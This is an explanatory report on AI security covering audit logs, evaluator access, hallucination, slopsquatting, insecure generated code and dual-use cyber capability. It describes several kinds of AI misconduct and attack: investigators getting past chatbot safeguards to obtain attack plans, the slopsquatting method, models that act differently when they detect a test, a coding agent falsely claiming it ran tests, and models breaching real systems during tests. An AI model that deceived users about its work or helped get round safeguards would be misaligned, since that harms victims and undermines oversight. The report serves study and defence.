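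A log that has been fixed can become incomplete again. Datadog, a monitoring software company, reported in September 2025 that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, did not log all the administrative actions listed in Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft corrected this, and Datadog confirmed in October that all four missing event types were being logged. In later tests, two of the four were again not logged consistently. Customers can check for such gaps by performing a known action and looking for it in the log, and they need to repeat the check after updates.

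### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that the provider and the organisation using the system can identify risks and monitor its operation. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or grade students. Both the provider and the organisation must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

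The EU's legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. They moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

An ordinary mail assistant is not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require the company to log what the assistant does. A system that ranks CVs is on the list, but the general duty to record relevant events does not explicitly require the log to contain the complete text given to the model. A provider could record only each CV's score and the time, leaving investigators unable to tell whether a hidden instruction in a CV had raised its score. The Act sets more detailed logging requirements only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features.

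The analysis should also check how long logs are kept. Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which is one to four days short of six months. A customer with a high-risk system would have to export the logs or arrange longer storage.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

A customer's log records how the customer used a model, but not how the provider trained it or whether the provider follows its own safety rules. Some AI companies let outside organisations examine these matters, on terms that have changed considerably within a few months.

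In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, so readers could not know what, if anything, had been removed.

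Such tests also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the finished model misses risks from earlier versions that a company already uses internally, and does not show how well the company's staff monitor those versions. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates models, says that a test of the finished product could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier.

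Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Each company therefore negotiates its own terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

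OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation examines an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Model and its raw reasoning, through an API | OpenAI had to approve the text |
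| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six staff for four months, within agreed rules | Public reports, with the right to explain limits on the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing tests of model behaviour | Own findings, subject to redaction and delay |

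The details about OpenAI's evaluators come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also concluded that the pilot was much more restrictive than promised.

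Wider access does not always give the public more evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently.

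METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This improved on the June terms because readers can tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, even if they cannot check it. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

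None of these agreements would help the company whose contract went astray, because the evaluators study how models and developers behave, not incidents at individual customers. The company would need a right to the provider's records in its own contract with the provider.

### When the log becomes the risk

A complete log of the mail assistant would contain every question the staff asked and every message the assistant read to answer them. An intruder who copied the log could read those messages without breaking into the mailboxes. The chat histories in DeepSeek's open database were a log of this kind. A complete log would also let managers read what employees asked in confidence, such as how to deal with an illness or make a complaint.

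In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, this conflict led to a court order. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to establish how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the best evidence was in users' conversations. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two earlier American cases had noted that the authors suing had no compelling evidence of such copying. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, so the publishers feared losing evidence.

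In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI therefore had to keep conversations that users deleted or held in temporary chats, even though those users were not parties to the case. The order did not affect business customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and answers after it replies. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

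The dispute then moved from storage to access. The court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions at the start of November.

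Both sides had a serious argument. Nobody can hold a company to account if it may delete the only evidence of what its product did. But when a lawsuit between two companies can suspend deletion for millions of people, a promise to delete their data holds only until a court orders otherwise. The order could not reach text covered by the exemption for zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored it.

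Sampling reduces the exposure and works well for estimating how often something happens. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples. A sample is of little use for investigating a single incident, because the relevant conversation is unlikely to be in it.

Removing names offers limited protection because people identify themselves in what they write. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of user names. Reporters soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from her searches about her town and family. Chatbot conversations contain far more detail than search queries. The court's sample was safer than AOL's release mainly because only a limited group of lawyers and experts could see it, and they had to keep it confidential.

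A provider can also leave the text of each conversation with the customer and store only a hash, the short fingerprint that Luo and colleagues use in their signatures. If the customer later produces the text, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. But if the customer has lost the text or chooses not to produce it, the hash reveals nothing useful.

OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, an arrangement for customers with zero data retention. The text stays on the customer's own systems or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's software analyses it for signs of serious abuse without giving staff access, then discards it and keeps only narrowly defined signals. This would let OpenAI notice patterns of abuse that are not visible in any single request. It is less suitable for audits, because the signals cover only what OpenAI chose in advance to look for. An investigator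 with a new question would still need the customer's copy, and outsiders would have to trust that OpenAI's software discards what it should.

For the mail assistant, the company could store the record of actions separately from the text. It could keep the model version, the identifiers of the files opened, the tool calls, the approvals and a hash of each prompt for a year or more, since these reveal relatively little about what people wrote. It could encrypt the complete prompts, delete them after perhaps 90 days, require two people from different departments to unlock them, and log each access. If the company discovers within those 90 days that a contract was stolen, investigators can find the sentence that caused the theft. After that, they will still know which message the assistant had read, but will need to find another copy to see what it said.

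## Hallucination and harmful output: failures that need no attacker

The mail assistant can give a false answer to an employee's ordinary question even if every connection, permission and log works as it should. Such failures are hard to place in a security analysis because they need no attacker. Some harm people directly, while others create openings that an attacker can use later.

### What counts as a hallucination

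A *hallucination*, which NIST calls confabulation, is false output that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Other failures can look the same to the user. For example, the employee might ask when a supplier expects to be paid and get a wrong date.

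| Failure | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The supplier's messages contain no date, and the model made one up | A model that admits it does not know |
| Outdated answer | The supplier changed the date in a later message that the search missed | Better retrieval |
| Planted falsehood | A fraudster posing as the supplier sent a false date | Checks on the sender |
| Lie | The model had the right date and gave another in order to mislead | Training and monitoring against deception |

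Planted falsehoods work best on topics with little other information. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes how hostile actors influence chatbots by targeting "data voids", topics on which authoritative information is scarce.

Lies are the hardest of these to identify, because a liar must know the truth and intend to mislead. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether certain software packages existed, including some that the models had invented. Three of the four answered correctly more than 75% of the time. A model can therefore produce a false name that it would often reject if asked directly. This does not show that it lied, because it may not have made that judgement when it wrote the name.

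### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of development. In the first, the model learns to imitate its training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly in that text. A person's birthday can't be inferred from such patterns, so a model that hasn't learned it can only produce a plausible date.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, leaving out some correction terms,

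error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The correction terms are small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and if the model is *calibrated*. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, just as it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain. The first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models.

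When facts follow no pattern, a model's error rate on them after pretraining should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how many things remain unseen from the number seen exactly once. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

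Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most questions.

In the second stage, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and they could teach it to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. The model would average 0.2 points by guessing and get zero for admitting ignorance.

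They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the same guess now earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7

points on average, and "I don't know" is the better answer. The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring rules, so it does not tell us how much hallucination would fall.

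### Error rates on voting questions

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of chatbots on questions where a wrong answer could keep someone from voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions from Google's most common autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics given in October were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

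Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

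Other tests gave very different rates. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) each report on one. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) describes the Washington Post's own test.

| Reported by | Material | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
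|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October | Answers on voting logistics from seven chatbots | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Nix, September | Chatbots' answers about voting | An incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government, May | Election answers from four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Over 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots, covering every US county | Not saying which congressional district an address was in | 48% |

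These figures cannot show whether chatbots improved between May and October, because each test counted something different. They are also not hallucination rates, because they include errors that a model would have repeated even if it never made anything up. Some errors were inventions, such as a Missouri Senate race that ChatGPT added to a voter guide. But Schaul and Duncan found that errors often came from websites the chatbots cited, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated.

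Developers can reduce these errors without changing the model. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Schaul and Duncan write that such partnerships at OpenAI and Anthropic did not prevent significant errors.

### Right once is not right every time

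A company that automates a task needs to know whether the model will get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models received every question six times, without search or other tools.

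They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A single wrong answer in six reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group.

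| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If each answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had carried an independent 2.2% chance of error, the model would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Testing finds such errors more easily than random ones, but asking again does not correct them.

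About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, rather than from inventing facts. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A few of Claude's failures were refusals, and without them Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%. Misread images matter for a mail assistant when suppliers send scanned invoices.

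The scores don't measure error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% correctly on the 136 original questions from which the researchers made the variants.

Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct output, not stable servers. A provider could keep a promise of 99.9% availability while the model miscounts the same mugs every time.

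### When an attacker registers an invented name

Programmers usually install some *packages*, ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often recommend packages, some of which do not exist. Normally the installation then fails and the programmer looks for another package.

In *slopsquatting*, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes which recommended packages do not exist, and uploads malicious software under one of those names. When the model later recommends that name to a programmer who trusts it, the programmer installs the attacker's code. The attacker needs no access to the model's provider or the victim's network. Transport security works as intended but does not prevent the attack, because the connection to the package registry is encrypted and the file arrives exactly as the attacker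 published it.

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how many such names models produce. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collected 2.23 million package recommendations. Of these, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and they contained 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

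An attacker also needs to predict which names will come up again. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented package name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore register the names that recur and ignore the rest. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that a researcher registered an empty package under a commonly invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

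Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek, the only open model, did no worse than the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues obtained many of their package names by asking the models to list the packages they needed, whereas Churilov took them from the code and installation commands.

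All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of several providers at once, though the registries' rules block some of the names. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

Few people seem to be registering these invented names yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware. npm has taken over at least 13 of these, so attackers cannot reuse them.

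Smaller open models still invent far more package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. Retrieval reduced this to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is writing them. But checking that a package exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered the invented name. A company is safer with a list of packages that its own staff have approved.

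### Insecure code that works

Models also write code that does what the programmer asked but contains a security flaw. In one common type, a website takes an image's file name from the web address and opens whatever file has that name. A visitor can then change the name and read private files from the server. The programmer may never notice, because the images display correctly.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 programming tasks to seven AI tools. On one task, Google's Gemini wrote this flaw, while IBM's watsonx used a function that keeps visitors inside the image folder. All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the flaws were of critical or high severity. That severity largely reflects the test design, because the researchers chose tasks to provoke particular flaws and rated the intended flaw critical or high for 75 of the 81.

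In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote complete Chrome extensions from 140 descriptions, with a general instruction to make them secure. Depending on the model, 18% to 50% of the extensions were vulnerable. For extensions that handle logins, the rate reached 83% with some models. Models that reason before answering were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code for 49% of the descriptions and OpenAI's o3-mini for 29%, the same rate as GPT-4o, which does not reason first. The researchers looked for dangerous data flows but did not try to exploit them.

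Both studies appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often today's models make such mistakes. They do show that a review has to check the customer's software, because the flaw ends up there and neither a test of the AI provider's servers nor a functional test of the new program would reveal it.

### Kinds of harmful output

*Output harm* is harm caused by what a model says or produces, with or without an attacker. It has four main kinds.

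Dangerous advice leads people to hurt themselves or others, such as when a model gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine. Abuse covers threats, humiliation and sexual harassment, whether the model directs them at its user or writes them for someone to send. Discrimination means treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. For example, a model that ranks job applicants might score the same CV lower under a different name. Deception leaves someone with a false belief that serves a purpose other than informing them, such as when a coding agent reports that it ran tests it skipped. Help with building weapons or attacking computers is a separate problem because the harm comes from correct answers.

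A reader can often recognise abuse in a single reply, but discrimination may only show up when an analyst compares many, since each can look reasonable by itself. Security teams are used to reports that demonstrate a flaw with one example, which may be impossible for discrimination.

### Why severity is hard to score

The same words can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A pharmacist would probably notice that a dose was ten times too high, but a frightened parent might not. A cruel insult may suit a character in a novel but do damage when a chatbot says it to a lonely teenager. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users.

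Security teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3, which Morkonda and colleagues used, calculates a flaw's impact from the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each letter scores 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low damage and 0.56 for high damage. The wrong dose damages none of the three, which is why it failed the property test. The impact is therefore 0, which makes the overall score 0 even if the child dies.

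An analyst could get around this by treating a false answer as damage to integrity. But then a fatal dose and an error that costs a company a large sum could both be rated high, and the formula would not distinguish them. The rest of the score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, which makes no sense when an honest user asks an ordinary question. Version 4 can take physical injury into account, but only as a consequence of lost integrity or availability, and it still doesn't cover humiliation or discrimination.

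A scale for output harm would need other criteria: how badly the person could be hurt, whether the damage can be undone, how many people will get the same answer, and whether they would be likely to notice the mistake before acting on it.

### The case for and against including them

Security covers accidents as well as attacks. Companies keep backups because disks fail and because criminals delete files, and both count as threats to availability. By the same reasoning, it would be odd to study an assistant's resistance to hostile emails but ignore hallucination, which is a much more frequent way for it to cause a late payment. Slopsquatting is also a practical reason to include hallucination. An invented package name looks like a quality problem, but it becomes a way to break in as soon as someone registers it, and a team that had excluded hallucinations from its work would not have been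 watching for it.

One objection to treating false answers as security vulnerabilities is that someone who is good at finding unpatched servers may not know whether a medical answer is right. There may also be nothing to patch, since developers can make a false answer rarer but usually cannot show that they have removed it. And if every false answer counted as a vulnerability, reports of wrong dates and bad recipes would take attention away from stolen passwords, and nobody could call a general chatbot secure without vouching for everything it might say.

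These objections are good reasons not to make security staff responsible for the truth of every answer. They are weaker when a program acts on an answer without a person checking it, or when an attacker can predict the error and profit from it. In those cases the security team can help without knowing the right answer, for example by restricting which packages an agent may install or requiring approval before it pays an invoice.

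### Two meanings of integrity

Part of this disagreement comes from the word *integrity*. It can mean that nobody has altered the data without permission since its author sent or stored it. It can also mean that the data is correct. Data often has both properties, but it can have either one without the other.

Suppose a supplier's email asks for payment "on the usual terms" and names no date. The employee asks the mail assistant for the deadline, and it invents one, "30 June". Nobody has altered the supplier's email or the assistant's answer. A signature of the kind Luo and colleagues propose, if extended to cover ordinary prose, would confirm that the answer reached the employee as the model produced it. The invented date is an integrity failure only if integrity requires data to be correct as well as unaltered.

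| Case | Is the data unaltered? | Is the data correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile relay changes the date in the answer | No | No |
| The model invents a deadline | Yes | No |
| The supplier types the wrong date and the assistant repeats it | Yes | No |
| Someone tampers with a wrong date and happens to put it right | No | Yes |

The invented deadline becomes more serious if the assistant can also enter dates in the company's accounts. Access controls will not flag the false entry, because the assistant had permission to make it, and backups will preserve it.

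Requiring correct data would cover this case, but it would also count the supplier's typing error as the assistant's failure, even though the assistant had no way to detect it. It is more practical to require that the answer match its source. The software can make the model quote the sentence that contains the deadline, then check that the sentence appears in the email. The invented date would fail this check because the email contains no such sentence. The supplier's mistake would pass, as would a delivery date mistaken for the payment date, so an employee should still read the quoted sentence before paying.

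An analyst who reports that a system "protects integrity" should therefore say which meaning applies. The report is clearer if it uses "integrity" only to mean that data is unaltered and covers accuracy separately, with the questions the testers asked and the share of wrong answers.

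## Dual-use capability: when the working product is the risk

An answer can be accurate, reach the user unaltered and still help someone commit a crime. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the open entry points on a network. A security team uses it to find and close those entry points, but a criminal can use the same program to get in. A *dual-use capability* is a model's ability to do something that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as finding flaws in software or explaining how a dangerous microbe spreads.

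### A product that works as designed

With a dual-use capability, the model may be doing what its developer trained it to do, for a user with a valid account, and the victim may never have heard of the product. Security teams are more used to reports that identify a weakness in a product, an outsider who could exploit it and a customer who would be harmed. Oathout and colleagues recount a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The tool did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and the group did not need to break into Anthropic's servers.

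There is no obvious patch either, because a developer who removed a model's ability to find software flaws would also take it away from the people who fix them.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, defines these models as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts obtain biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards that try to keep users from accessing these abilities.

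NIST also distinguishes unauthorised access, such as breaking in to copy a model, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose. Rescorla and Korver made nearly the same distinction in 2003, using the example of an employee who may send mail but not viruses. Infrastructure security deals mainly with unauthorised access.

Dual-use capability concerns companies that only use an AI product as well as the provider, because an outsider who hijacks the mail assistant can also use the model's skills. If the assistant can run code on the company's network, those skills could include an expert's ability to attack other machines. That ability adds little if the assistant can only read and send mail.

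### Measuring what a model can do

Evaluators usually measure capability with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. NIST advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. Evaluators should also allow for attackers who have more time and money than they do.

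OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In an outside test by Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

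These tests can do damage. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as using exposed passwords or keys. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during such a test. A laboratory therefore needs a well-isolated network before it can safely test how dangerous a model is.

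### The Zero Energy results

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that evaluators let a model attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to resemble a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take human experts 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

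AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers wrote a threat model and had the security design reviewed, as a careful company would. They did not plant an attack route for the models to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's part of the network.

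The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and two news reports, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
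| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that rate would give a defender little reassurance, because an attacker could try again for $168.

The models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI also published a long list of conditions, which Zorz summarises.

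| Condition | What it means for a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Public users would face refusals and monitoring |
| Automated protection ran, but nobody responded to alerts | A staffed security team might stop an attack that lasts 15 hours |
| One Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | A fully updated network would be harder to attack |
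| A router error let the models reach protected services directly | The models could skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete |
| The network had no cloud services, real users or old software | Real networks differ, and some are easier to attack |
| No human guided the models | A skilled attacker working with the model might do better |

Most of these conditions made the task easier. The router error matters most to whether the models could have got in from outside, and the missing security team matters to whether they could have stayed unnoticed. The result is still strong evidence that a model can work out its own attack inside a network built to good standards, which no public model had done before in AISI's tests.

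### Testing the safeguards

A test of safeguards checks whether an attacker can get dangerous help from the product as sold. NIST recommends giving testers at least as much information as an attacker would have and finding the lowest level of access they need to succeed.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, ran covert tests on the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, with each platform randomly assigned to one. All four produced plans within 12 hours, and GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

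GAO's requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The safeguards detected the danger without stopping it, which is still useful if the provider's staff see the alert in time to act. GAO did not reveal which results belonged to which company, and it gave each platform only one scenario, so its findings cannot be used to rank the platforms. Company officials generally said they would continue to improve safety.

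In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at the testing company Scale AI compared six models on 1,849 requests related to cyberattacks. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), produced violations for 44% of the requests. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Each test consisted of a single message, so the figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could get.

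OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone are not enough, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen conversations, looks for abuse afterwards, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

### How much help the model adds

Someone who gets an attack plan from a chatbot might have found the same material in a library. NIST's draft therefore applies to *marginal risk*, the additional risk that a model introduces beyond existing tools. In a simplified form,

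added harm = (N₁ · p₁ − N₀ · p₀) · L

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p is each one's chance of success and L is the average loss from a successful attack. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it.

Suppose 100 skilled attackers each have a 5% chance of succeeding, so about five succeed. A new model raises their chance to 6% and leads 900 beginners to try, each with a 1% chance. About 15 attacks now succeed, and beginners carry out nine of the ten additional ones. An experiment with only experts would miss nearly all of the added harm.

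Researchers can partly estimate how much a model helps an attacker by giving one group the model and another only a search engine, then comparing how far they get with a harmless substitute task. AISI's range did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a finding that a plan is feasible, like GAO's, does not establish that the planner needed AI. Oathout and colleagues use a simpler measure that works on a single conversation, asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

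Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. The agency said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The tools instead changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. Evaluators who look only for knowledge that a model adds would have recorded no risk here, although the number of attacks was rising.

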